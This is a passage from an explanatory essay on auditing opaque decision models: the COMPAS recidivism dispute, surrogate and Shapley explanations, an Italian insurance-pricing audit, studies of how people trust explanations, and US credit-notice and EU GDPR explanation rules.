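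Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed the report in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Northpointe objected, among other things, that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the errors. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity is larger when only high scores are counted as high risk. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be rated high risk.

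### Does COMPAS depend on race?

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica's regression does not show that COMPAS uses race or proxies for it, apart from age and criminal history. Race correlates with age in the Broward County data, where the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones. ProPublica's three age bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If COMPAS gives younger people in that band higher scores, and the Black defendants in it are younger on average, the regression will credit race with part of the effect of age. (A 2018 preprint of the paper said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line relationship with age. The published version correctly describes the bands.)

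Rudin and her co-authors investigated how COMPAS uses age, starting from a formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. According to the guide, the score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales for violence, noncompliance, and work and education. Only the two ages can lower the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors, and comparing these lowest scores across ages should show what age contributes.

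These lowest scores lie on a curve, whereas they would lie on a straight line if the guide's formula were exact. On COMPAS's raw scale, before conversion to a number from 1 to 10, the general score falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Between the ages of 26 and 44 it falls by about 0.8 points, and ProPublica's regression could not attribute any of that fall to age.

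Northpointe's response seems to support the finding. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company called the formula an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope.

The researchers then subtracted their estimate of age's contribution and trained several models, with and without race as an input, to predict the rest of the general score. Boosted trees, the most accurate kind of model, had a root mean squared error of 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. Since a model without race did almost as well, they hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

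This is a good reply to ProPublica's regression, but it is weaker evidence for their own hypothesis. A feature can barely improve accuracy and still shift one group's scores noticeably. Suppose half the defendants are Black, as in ProPublica's sample, and being Black adds a fixed amount d to the score, independently of the other features. Leaving race out would add d²/4 to the average squared error. The actual increase was about 0.015, which gives a d of about 0.25 points. For someone under 33, being four years younger has a similar effect. A shift of that size could come from survey answers that correlate with race, so it would not show that COMPAS receives race as an input.

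Rudin and her co-authors' data lacked many of those survey answers, including all 12 on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. They suspect that both sets of answers correlate strongly with race. One item, for example, is about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage.

The missing items also limit what the data can show about criminal history. At first the researchers found that COMPAS depended on it surprisingly little. Northpointe then pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a clearer pattern, and they now think cleaner data might reveal how the score uses criminal history.

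Even the number of inputs to the score is easy to misjudge. The company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 variables critics often say COMPAS uses are not predictors in the risk score. Rudin and her co-authors accept that the score for violent recidivism uses at most 26 of them.

### Why the error rates differ

The difference in error rates comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it does not depend on how COMPAS uses age or race. Northpointe did not deny the difference, but argued that the score is unbiased because a higher score means roughly the same risk for both groups, as the last row of ProPublica's table shows. On this view, unequal error rates are expected when groups reoffend at different rates.

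The arithmetic supports much of this argument. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, q the share of its higher-scoring members who reoffend, and m the share of its reoffenders who score low. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher score is then

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q] × (1 − m)

In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Across all defendants, 61 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffended, and 37 per cent of those who reoffended had been labelled low risk. If these two overall rates had applied to each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, compared with actual rates of 45 and 23 per cent. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if the score worked equally well for both groups by Northpointe's standard.

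Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was still about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica should have adjusted the error rates for age, since its own regression treated age as a legitimate factor.

ProPublica replied that Northpointe's argument was true but incomplete, because the company had looked at the score from the judge's point of view. A defendant who would not have reoffended can lose the chance of release because of a high score, and in Broward County this error was about twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants. The disparity is a reason for concern whether it comes from race, age or the answer to a question about jobs, but it does not show which of these COMPAS uses.

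### What the Broward County records can settle

The records are good evidence of how scores and errors differed by race in one county in 2013 and 2014. However, ProPublica estimated that 3.75 per cent of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong, and new arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in recorded reoffending rates reflects policing.

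The records cannot show how much COMPAS depends on race or its proxies, because many different formulas fit them about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) searched through models that approximate COMPAS well and identified those that rely on race the most and the least.

Someone who could run COMPAS would have a much easier task. They could change one defendant's questionnaire answer about finding a job and see whether the score moved. Northpointe says that the agencies using its tools have full access to the variables and scoring logic, so a county could probably do this. Defendants do not have that access. Rudin and her co-authors describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could not show that the mistake had affected his score, though running the form again with the correct answer would have shown it.

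Access would also help explain some odd scores. One man in the data had 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but received the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and her co-authors think that someone probably entered his record incorrectly or left it out, but they could not check without the form and the formula.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Distill-and-Compare, which Tan and colleagues designed for auditors who cannot query a model, trains two transparent models on the same people and features. One, the mimic model, predicts the score that the opaque model gave. The other, the outcome model, predicts what actually happened. Both have the form

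g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each hᵢ is a curve showing the contribution of one feature, each hᵢⱼ shows the joint contribution of two, and g puts the prediction on a suitable scale. Because the models have the same form, an auditor can subtract one feature's curve from the other to see where the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.

The researchers first tried the method on two scores whose features they knew. One, a formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the police had a weapon, gave three features weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, even though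 they helped the outcome model make predictions.

These results are encouraging for surrogates. As with the linear surrogate that found the redlining lender's rule, the records probably contained the features that the scores used and enough variation to tell those features apart.

COMPAS was much harder to mimic. No model that Tan and colleagues tried, including a random forest, had a root mean squared error below 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which suggests that the problem was missing features rather than too few cases.

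A statistical test for missing features supports this conclusion. If a score uses a feature that is missing from the records but helps predict the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should both make large errors on many of the same people, so the sizes of their errors should be positively correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores.

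The test can miss a feature that affects the score but does not help predict the outcome. If the redlining lender's zip codes had no relation to default, leaving them out of the records would make the mimic model inaccurate but would not make the outcome model less accurate, so the two models' errors need not be correlated. An auditor could then accept records that lack the only feature the lender uses.

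Given these limits, the COMPAS results are suggestive at best. The two models showed similar effects for prior offences, but the mimic model assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcome model did. It also assigned women more risk than their outcomes justified. Rudin and her co-authors object that any surrogate fitted to ProPublica's features could be wrong even about the effects of the features it includes. If age correlates with survey answers missing from ProPublica's data, for example, the curve for age will include part of the effect of those answers, and the same could be true of the curve for race.

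Tan and colleagues recommend giving the mimic model protected features such as race, even if the original model does not use them. They suggest that a flat curve for race is a sign that the original is not racially biased. The redlining lender is a counterexample, because a mimic model with both race and zip code would have a flat curve for race despite the large racial gap in the lender's denials.

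Tan and colleagues also applied the method to LendingClub's data on loans from 2007 to 2011. A home mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later ones. LendingClub's risk scores varied less with these conditions than actual defaults did. The researchers suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model.

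### Changing one answer on an insurance form

Car insurance in Italy is easier to audit by intervention, because anyone can fill in the form on a price comparison website. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes an audit published in 2021, in which Fabris and colleagues collected quotes from nine companies for about 2,000 hypothetical drivers to estimate the direct effects of gender and birthplace on price. Quotes for drivers born in Laos were up to €1,000 higher than for similar drivers born in Milan.

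*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit with quotes from January 2024. Its 7,680 queries covered every combination of the values chosen for ten characteristics: gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, marital status, education, employment, type of car, annual mileage and claims class. This allowed comparisons between pairs of drivers who differed in only one characteristic.

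Prices on a website can change for unrelated reasons, so the researchers randomised the order of the queries and submitted some identical queries twice. For 98 per cent of these control pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other. The table shows how much more the first driver in each pair paid than the second.

| Pair | Cheapest quotes within €5 | Median difference, cheapest quote | Mean difference, cheapest quote | Mean difference, five cheapest quotes |
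|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman or man | 89% | €0 | €4 | €4 |
| Born in Rome or Milan | 25% | €8 | €7 | €4 |
| Born in Naples or Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 | €128 |
| Born in China or Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 | €200 |
| Born in Morocco or Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 | €371 |
| Living in Naples or Milan | 31% | €147 | €367 | €657 |
| Identical drivers | 98% | €0 | €7 | €10 |

Rondina and colleagues found strong evidence that the quotes depend on birthplace. Each driver born in Morocco had a counterpart born in Milan who was the same age, lived in the same city and drove the same type of car, so they did not have to assume a form for the effect of age. ProPublica did have to assume one before it could estimate the effect of race, and a poor assumption could have distorted its result.

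The city result comes closest to a test for redlining, though it compares whole cities, not neighbourhoods. (The paper's discussion gives €128 as the average difference between residents of the two cities, but its tables list that figure under birthplace.) The effect varied widely with the rest of the profile, so an average would be a poor explanation of any one driver's price. In 5 per cent of pairs, the cheapest quote was at least €1,752 higher in Naples, and in another 5 per cent it was at least €255 lower.

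The result for gender shows that an average can also hide an effect. The mean difference of €4 is smaller than the €7 between identical drivers, so there is no sign that either sex pays more overall. But for the average of the five cheapest quotes, only 78 per cent of the pairs were within €5 of each other, compared with 98 per cent of the control pairs. Gender therefore seems to change some quotes, in favour of women for some profiles and men for others.

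An insurer that charges more in Naples is not necessarily acting unfairly, because driving there might lead to more expensive claims. Rondina and colleagues doubt this, because official statistics for 2022 show more accidents and a higher death rate in Milan. Those figures don't settle the question, since neither measures the cost of claims per insured driver. A price difference by birthplace is harder to justify when the drivers live in the same city and have the same claims class.

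The audit also cannot show which company's pricing formula produces a difference, only that the offers a customer sees depend on birthplace. One insurer quoted only for residents of Milan, and another quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco. If a cheap insurer declines to quote, the lowest price on the website can rise even if none of the remaining insurers considers birthplace.

The averages also do not describe what Italian drivers typically pay, because they weight every profile equally. A widowed 25-year-old with no qualifications counts as much as a far more common kind of customer. Some profiles that look implausible do exist. For instance, a 25-year-old can have an excellent claims class because Italians can inherit one from a relative. The study covers one website, two ages and two cities of residence. The website blocked automated queries, and the researchers had to drop some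 values from the original audit, including drivers aged 18 and residents of Rome.

### A proxy made of two signals

Tests that change one field can also miss a proxy made up of several fields. *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services AI Task Force* (Merrill, 2019) described a used-car lender whose model treated loans on high-mileage cars as riskier and borrowers from one state as slightly less risky. Neither signal alone seemed to raise concerns about redlining, but together they predicted that a borrower was African American and more likely to be denied.

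A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a lender's customers divide equally into four groups:

| Share of borrowers who are Black | From the state | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| High-mileage car | 60% | 20% |
| Low-mileage car | 20% | 60% |

Black borrowers make up 40 per cent of those with high-mileage cars and 40 per cent of those with low-mileage cars. They also make up 40 per cent of borrowers from the state and 40 per cent of those from elsewhere. Race can't be predicted from either mileage or origin alone, but it can be predicted well from the two together.

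Changing the mileage or the state on an application would show whether the model uses them, but it would not reveal this pattern, which is a fact about the borrowers. To find it, the lender would need to know or estimate the race of real borrowers. It could then test how the model treats each combination of mileage and state. An audit for proxies therefore needs observational data as well as interventions.

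Merrill's account is hard to assess. He gave no figures, did not name the lender or the state, and did not explain which combination led to more denials. That last detail matters because one of the two signals lowered the estimated risk. He also had a commercial interest in the story as chief executive of ZestFinance, which sells software for explaining credit models. He told the same task force that most other explanation methods "don't actually work".

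## How people read unfaithful explanations

Most people who receive an explanation cannot query the model or audit its records. A judge, a loan officer or a rejected applicant has to evaluate the explanation just by reading it. Researchers have tested whether readers notice when an explanation misdescribes a model, and whether explanations improve people's decisions.

### Law students and a bail model

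Lakkaraju and Bastani, who proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead, also tested how people respond to misleading surrogates. They recruited 47 law students who were all at least somewhat familiar with the bail process, including 16 who said they knew it in depth. The students marked which of 37 features of defendants a model should and should not use to predict whether someone released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender were the clear choices to leave out. The features they most wanted it to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

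The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two wanted features. It consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. They also prepared three surrogates that used different features. In the main test, they showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the surrogates, chosen at random for each student, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

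| What the student saw | Names race and gender | Names jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, and the students' written reasons support this. The paper reports that a misleading explanation made people up to 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. That figure compares trust after seeing the third surrogate with trust after seeing the model itself.

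The paper does not give the group sizes, but 41 people in four groups is about ten per group, so one answer could shift a group's result by about ten percentage points. The gap between 10 and 70 per cent is still unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be, so there is little evidence that naming the wanted features increased trust further.

The students' answers were reasonable, since they had no way to check whether a surrogate that left out race was describing a model that ignored it. The experiment did not include a model that ignored race, so it could not measure how often readers would reject an acceptable model because a surrogate wrongly named race. It also could not measure how readers respond to a surrogate that copies the model poorly, because all the surrogates had similar fidelity. And saying that one would deploy a model is different from relying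 on it in a real bail hearing. Still, explanations can be distorted on purpose, and the results suggest that leaving out an objectionable feature would often be enough to persuade readers to trust the model.

### Faithful explanations that name a proxy

Even a faithful explanation may not reveal discrimination if readers do not recognise that a feature is a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 people in the United States. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. For some participants the model used gender. For others it used the applicant's university, and some universities were women's colleges. In both cases the model predicted that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would repay on time.

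Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each displayed feature counted for or against the applicant. The model was a logistic regression and the bars came directly from its weights, so the chart faithfully represented how the model used those features.

Participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender than when they had no chart. A chart showing university made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. Participants shown either chart approved fewer women than those without one. Those without a chart tended to rely on their own opinions of the colleges, while some with a chart followed the model instead and wrote that applicants from women's colleges "didn't go to a good college".

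The charts made participants' predictions more accurate. But the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often, which gave an advantage to anyone who followed the model.

A faithful explanation of the redlining lender would name zip code, which a reader might also mistake for an ordinary measure of risk. That mistake may be less likely here, since many Americans probably know more about segregated neighbourhoods than about which colleges admit only women.

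### More confidence without better decisions

People who review cases for a bank or an insurer usually see an explanation alongside other evidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recreated this setting to compare eight versions of the Shapley value. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, the data behind it and, in most reviews, an explanation. The explanation showed the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then marked the case as a risk or not, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

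The results are odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than for the average explanation. The table gives five of the eight versions.

| How the version fills in absent features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws each one separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Draws them together from the whole population (interventional) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
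| Draws them from similar cases (observational) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Takes them from a case with a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Uses their averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |

Participants found the first version clearest, but none of the eight versions reliably improved their accuracy. For the first version, the margin of error on accuracy runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Accuracy depended far more on how wrong the model's score was, which suggests that people largely followed the score.

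The last three versions in the table significantly increased confidence. Observational values increased it most, even though they can credit features that the model ignores. Accuracy here meant judging the case correctly, and nobody asked participants what the model depended on, so these results do not show that observational values misled anyone about the model.

Standard computational tests of explanation quality did not predict what participants would find useful. None of the properties tested was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

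In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI system had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing its prediction and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to an AI system's suggestion after making their own choice. With a written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched 76.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. Experienced participants were better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones, switching 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of the time respectively.

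Explanations do help in some settings. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could not solve a problem did much better with a language model's reasoning than with its answer alone, while people who already knew how to solve it did best with only the answer. The reasoning may have helped because readers can check the steps of an argument, whereas a list of attributions gives them little to check.

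### Business research that treats explanations as findings

Explanations can mislead specialists too. A business researcher might train a model to predict which customers will leave, calculate its SHAP values and report them as facts about customers. But even an explanation that is faithful to the model may be wrong about the customers.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5 per cent treated explanations as evidence about the data. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the others. These figures depend on the team's judgements about wording, made with the help of a language model, and do not measure how many of the papers' conclusions were false.

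To find out how often this kind of inference fails, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, so they knew exactly how each feature affected the outcome. They varied the number of features, the correlations between them and the complexity of their effects. For each dataset, they searched for the most accurate model and applied SHAP and LIME to it.

They checked whether changing a feature moved the true outcome in the direction the explanation implied. They also ranked the features by importance, once according to the explanation and once according to the true rule, and calculated the rank correlation

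ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks and n is the number of features. A value of 1 means identical rankings.

Both methods did well on average but poorly on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5, and LIME gave the right direction only about half the time, no better than chance. Correlation between features did more harm than any other property of the data.

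Accurate models generally had better explanations, but accuracy didn't guarantee a good one. In one dataset, ten models had accuracies within 3 percentage points of one another, yet the same feature ranked first out of 20 by one model's SHAP values and 11th by another's.

Researchers with real data do not know the true rule, so they cannot calculate these scores. But they can train several equally accurate models and compare the explanations. Wang and colleagues found that explanations were more likely to match the truth when the models agreed on which features were important. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should test in other ways. Real data may well be harder than the simulations, because important causes are often missing from the records.

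The law students, the case reviewers and the business researchers relied on explanations for different purposes, so their results cannot be combined into a single measure of over-reliance. The explanation had a very large effect on the law students' judgements, probably because they had little else to go on. The case reviewers also had a risk score and the original data, and explanations changed their confidence more than their decisions. Many of the business researchers treated explanations as findings even though they had the training and the data to check their conclusions, which suggests that expertise alone does not prevent this mistake.

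### Warnings, disclosures and reliability scores

A warning may not be enough to make readers cautious. Most of the law students who saw a surrogate without race or gender trusted the model even though they had been warned. Because every student got the warning, the study cannot show whether trust would have been higher without it.

More specific information had some effect in the loan experiment. After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model approved women at less than 80 per cent of the rate for men, a common legal warning sign of discrimination. Where the model used the applicant's university, they also told some participants which colleges were mostly for women. Participants with this extra information were more likely to call the model unfair. Those who also had charts approved more women than before.

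But participants given both charts and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than those given neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have offset the harm done by the charts. Some participants struggled to remember which colleges were for women, so a label next to each college might have worked better.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning about a model's limitations with 418 UK adults. Participants rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, and one group first learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the result a lot. Compared with a minimal introduction, this warning affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, but only on three of the six measures of performance. It had no clear effect on how closely their overall trust matched performance,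 and the match between people's judgements and performance did not improve over the 15 cases.

Every participant in that study also saw a reliability score for each prediction, so the results do not show whether the score helped. The score measured how similar an image was to the model's training images, not whether an explanation was faithful.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes that disclaimers on AI advice are ineffective, but its evidence is weak. It surveyed 52 people, most of them young and highly educated, and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimers.

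None of these studies tested whether showing readers a surrogate's fidelity score would help. It may not help much, because the three bail surrogates had almost the same fidelity but led to very different levels of trust. A reader who saw "98 per cent" might even take it to mean that the reasons were correct.

Letting readers ask their own questions could work better. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six students who had not taken part in the main test explore different explanations of the bail model, and only one trusted the model. The students could ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Six people are too few to establish much. The tool also answers that question with rules that mention race even if the model never uses it, so readers might be just as quick to reject a model that ignores race.

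## What credit and data protection law requires of an explanation

Few readers can tell a false explanation from a true one, so it matters a good deal whether the law requires lenders to give true ones. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant which factors actually counted against her. In the European Union, people can demand to know how a company reached an automated decision about them. Both duties largely rule out giving a reason that only correlates with the decision.

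### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans credit discrimination and requires lenders to give specific reasons in writing when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a limit. A lender may instead tell applicants how to get the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the main provisions. A lender's notice must give the principal reasons, and telling an applicant only that she missed a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough.

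The regulation's official interpretations add that when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and must include every factor that was a principal reason. This is close to Fiddler Labs' standard of "all and only" the factors responsible for a prediction, except that a lender may omit minor ones.

If the redlining lender tells the low earner in zip B that her income was too low, it breaks both rules. Its model gives income no weight, and the notice omits zip code, the only factor that decided the case. That omission would be a violation even if a court accepted that the lender considered her income by giving it to the model.

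Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for denying credit. If the real reason is not listed, the lender must add it rather than tick the closest one. A lender that denied credit because of an applicant's location, for example, could not tick "income" because the form had no box for location. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Under the regulation's official interpretations, they must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant. "Zip code" is therefore probably sufficient, although an applicant might not realise that it points to redlining.

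The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five in some cases. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA. The score may be only one input to the lender's own model, and explaining the score does not show how the model used it.

The provisions the CFPB quotes do not mention Shapley values or surrogates, but they have implications for both. A notice based on observational Shapley values would name income as well as zip code, although the model does not score income, while one based on interventional values would name only zip code. Testing one change at a time could also fail. Suppose a lender denies anyone who lives in B or has a low income. It might find no reason to give a low earner in B, because changing either factor alone would not get her approved. Both factors count against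 her, so the notice should presumably name both.

### The withdrawn circular

In the circular, the CFPB said that lenders still owe specific reasons even when their models are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. It said lenders could not use a complex algorithm if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an existing model, only approximate the model. It added that lenders must be able to validate these approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

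The circular did not explain how to validate an explanation. JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements*, a commentary for lawyers, criticised it for giving lenders no guidance on how to comply. Closely matching the model's decisions cannot be enough, since the income rule matches 90 per cent of the redlining lender's decisions. A better check is to change the factor named in the notice and run the model again. The endnote was also too sweeping, as was Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, because a statement about part of a model's behaviour can be exactly true.

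In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal probably changed the law little, since the circular mostly restated rules that still exist elsewhere.

| Source | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Specific reasons | In force |
| Regulation B | Specific and principal reasons | In force |
| Official interpretations | Reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored | In force |
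| Circular 2022-03 | Validation of post-hoc approximations | Withdrawn |

The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The rules on notices therefore appear to be unchanged.

Only the interpretations, which the CFPB could amend, explicitly require reasons to be accurate. The statute requires specific reasons, and a court could reasonably infer from its wording that a factor with no influence on a refusal is not a reason for it.

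### Racial disparities under Regulation B

An accurate notice would reveal that the lender uses zip code. The resulting racial disparity is itself unlawful only if the law prohibits disparate impact, which occurs when a practice applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages a protected group more than others. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of their race or another protected characteristic.

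For decades Regulation B recognised disparate impact through an "effects test". According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), a consumer law organisation's critique, the test's wording dated from 1977 and cited legislative history showing that Congress intended such a test. The lender's denial rates of 80 per cent for minority applicants and 20 per cent for others could have supported a claim under that test, even though the model is never given applicants' race.

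Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. NCLC links the rule to a 2025 executive order that directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement. The CFPB defends its reading by noting that the Supreme Court has not held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims.

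Under the current regulation, the disparity alone does not violate ECOA. That could change, because courts interpret the statute for themselves, and it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The lawsuit that two organisations filed in October may answer that question. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute.

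ECOA still forbids lenders from discriminating based on race. A lender that chose its zip codes to keep minority applicants out would presumably violate it, but neither the records nor queries to the model can show why the lender chose them. An investigator would need other evidence, such as emails or testimony from the people who built the model.

The narrower rule makes it more important for an explanation to distinguish a model that uses race from one whose decisions correlate with race. Someone who mistook a surrogate that uses race for the lender's model would see disparate treatment, which ECOA bans, even though the lender's model has no race input.

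### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

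Articles 13 to 15 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Articles 13 and 14 cover what a company must tell people about its use of their data, whether the data came from them or from another source. Under article 15, people can request the information.

A company that calculates a credit score cannot always avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to someone else. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on a 2023 ruling, explains that the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as a decision in its own right because the bank relied on it heavily and almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

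The Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned how truthful the information must be. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the assessment the phone company had received.

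The Court of Justice held that article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal. A company must explain even a complex procedure, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

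If the redlining lender operated in Europe, citing "income" would fail this test. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out presenting a surrogate's logic as the model's own, though the judgment does not mention surrogates. A simplified explanation is acceptable, even expected, as long as it describes the procedure that produced the result.

It is less clear how anyone would catch a false explanation. A court-appointed expert thought the woman should receive the formula, the value it gave to each of her characteristics, and, so that she could check the explanation, a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her assessment. The list is observational data, so it would expose a false rule only if it included people for whom the true and false rules gave different scores.

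The Court did not require companies to give applicants such a list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake conflicted with the GDPR. A data protection authority can also demand all the information it needs for its work, which presumably includes the means to test the model.

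### Telling people what would have changed the result

The Court added that, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell the woman how far a variation in her personal data "would have led to a different result".

This is very close to an intervention on the model, like the two queries that showed the redlining lender relies on zip code, not income. A company that took its answer from past decisions or a surrogate would need to check that answer on the model itself.

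The remark concerns changes to the data, so it also fits Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a person's real attributes and the values entered into an algorithm. It does not require the company to predict what would have happened if the woman had earned more, moved to a better neighbourhood and applied from there.

But the Court did not specify that the other data must stay the same, or how many variations a company must report, so a company could choose one that is true but unhelpful. The lender that denies anyone who lives in B or has a low income could truthfully tell a low earner in B that a higher income would have made no difference, without mentioning that a higher income and a different address together would have got her the loan. Reporting only one variation may also leave out some of the data the company used. If a model uses zip code, age and debts, and a new zip code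 alone would reverse the denial, a company that reports only this does not disclose that it also used age and debts.

The table applies both sets of rules to four statements that the redlining lender might make to the low earner in B. The verdicts are inferences from the texts, since neither the CFPB's circular nor the Court's judgment deals with these statements.

| Statement | Regulation B | GDPR, article 15 |
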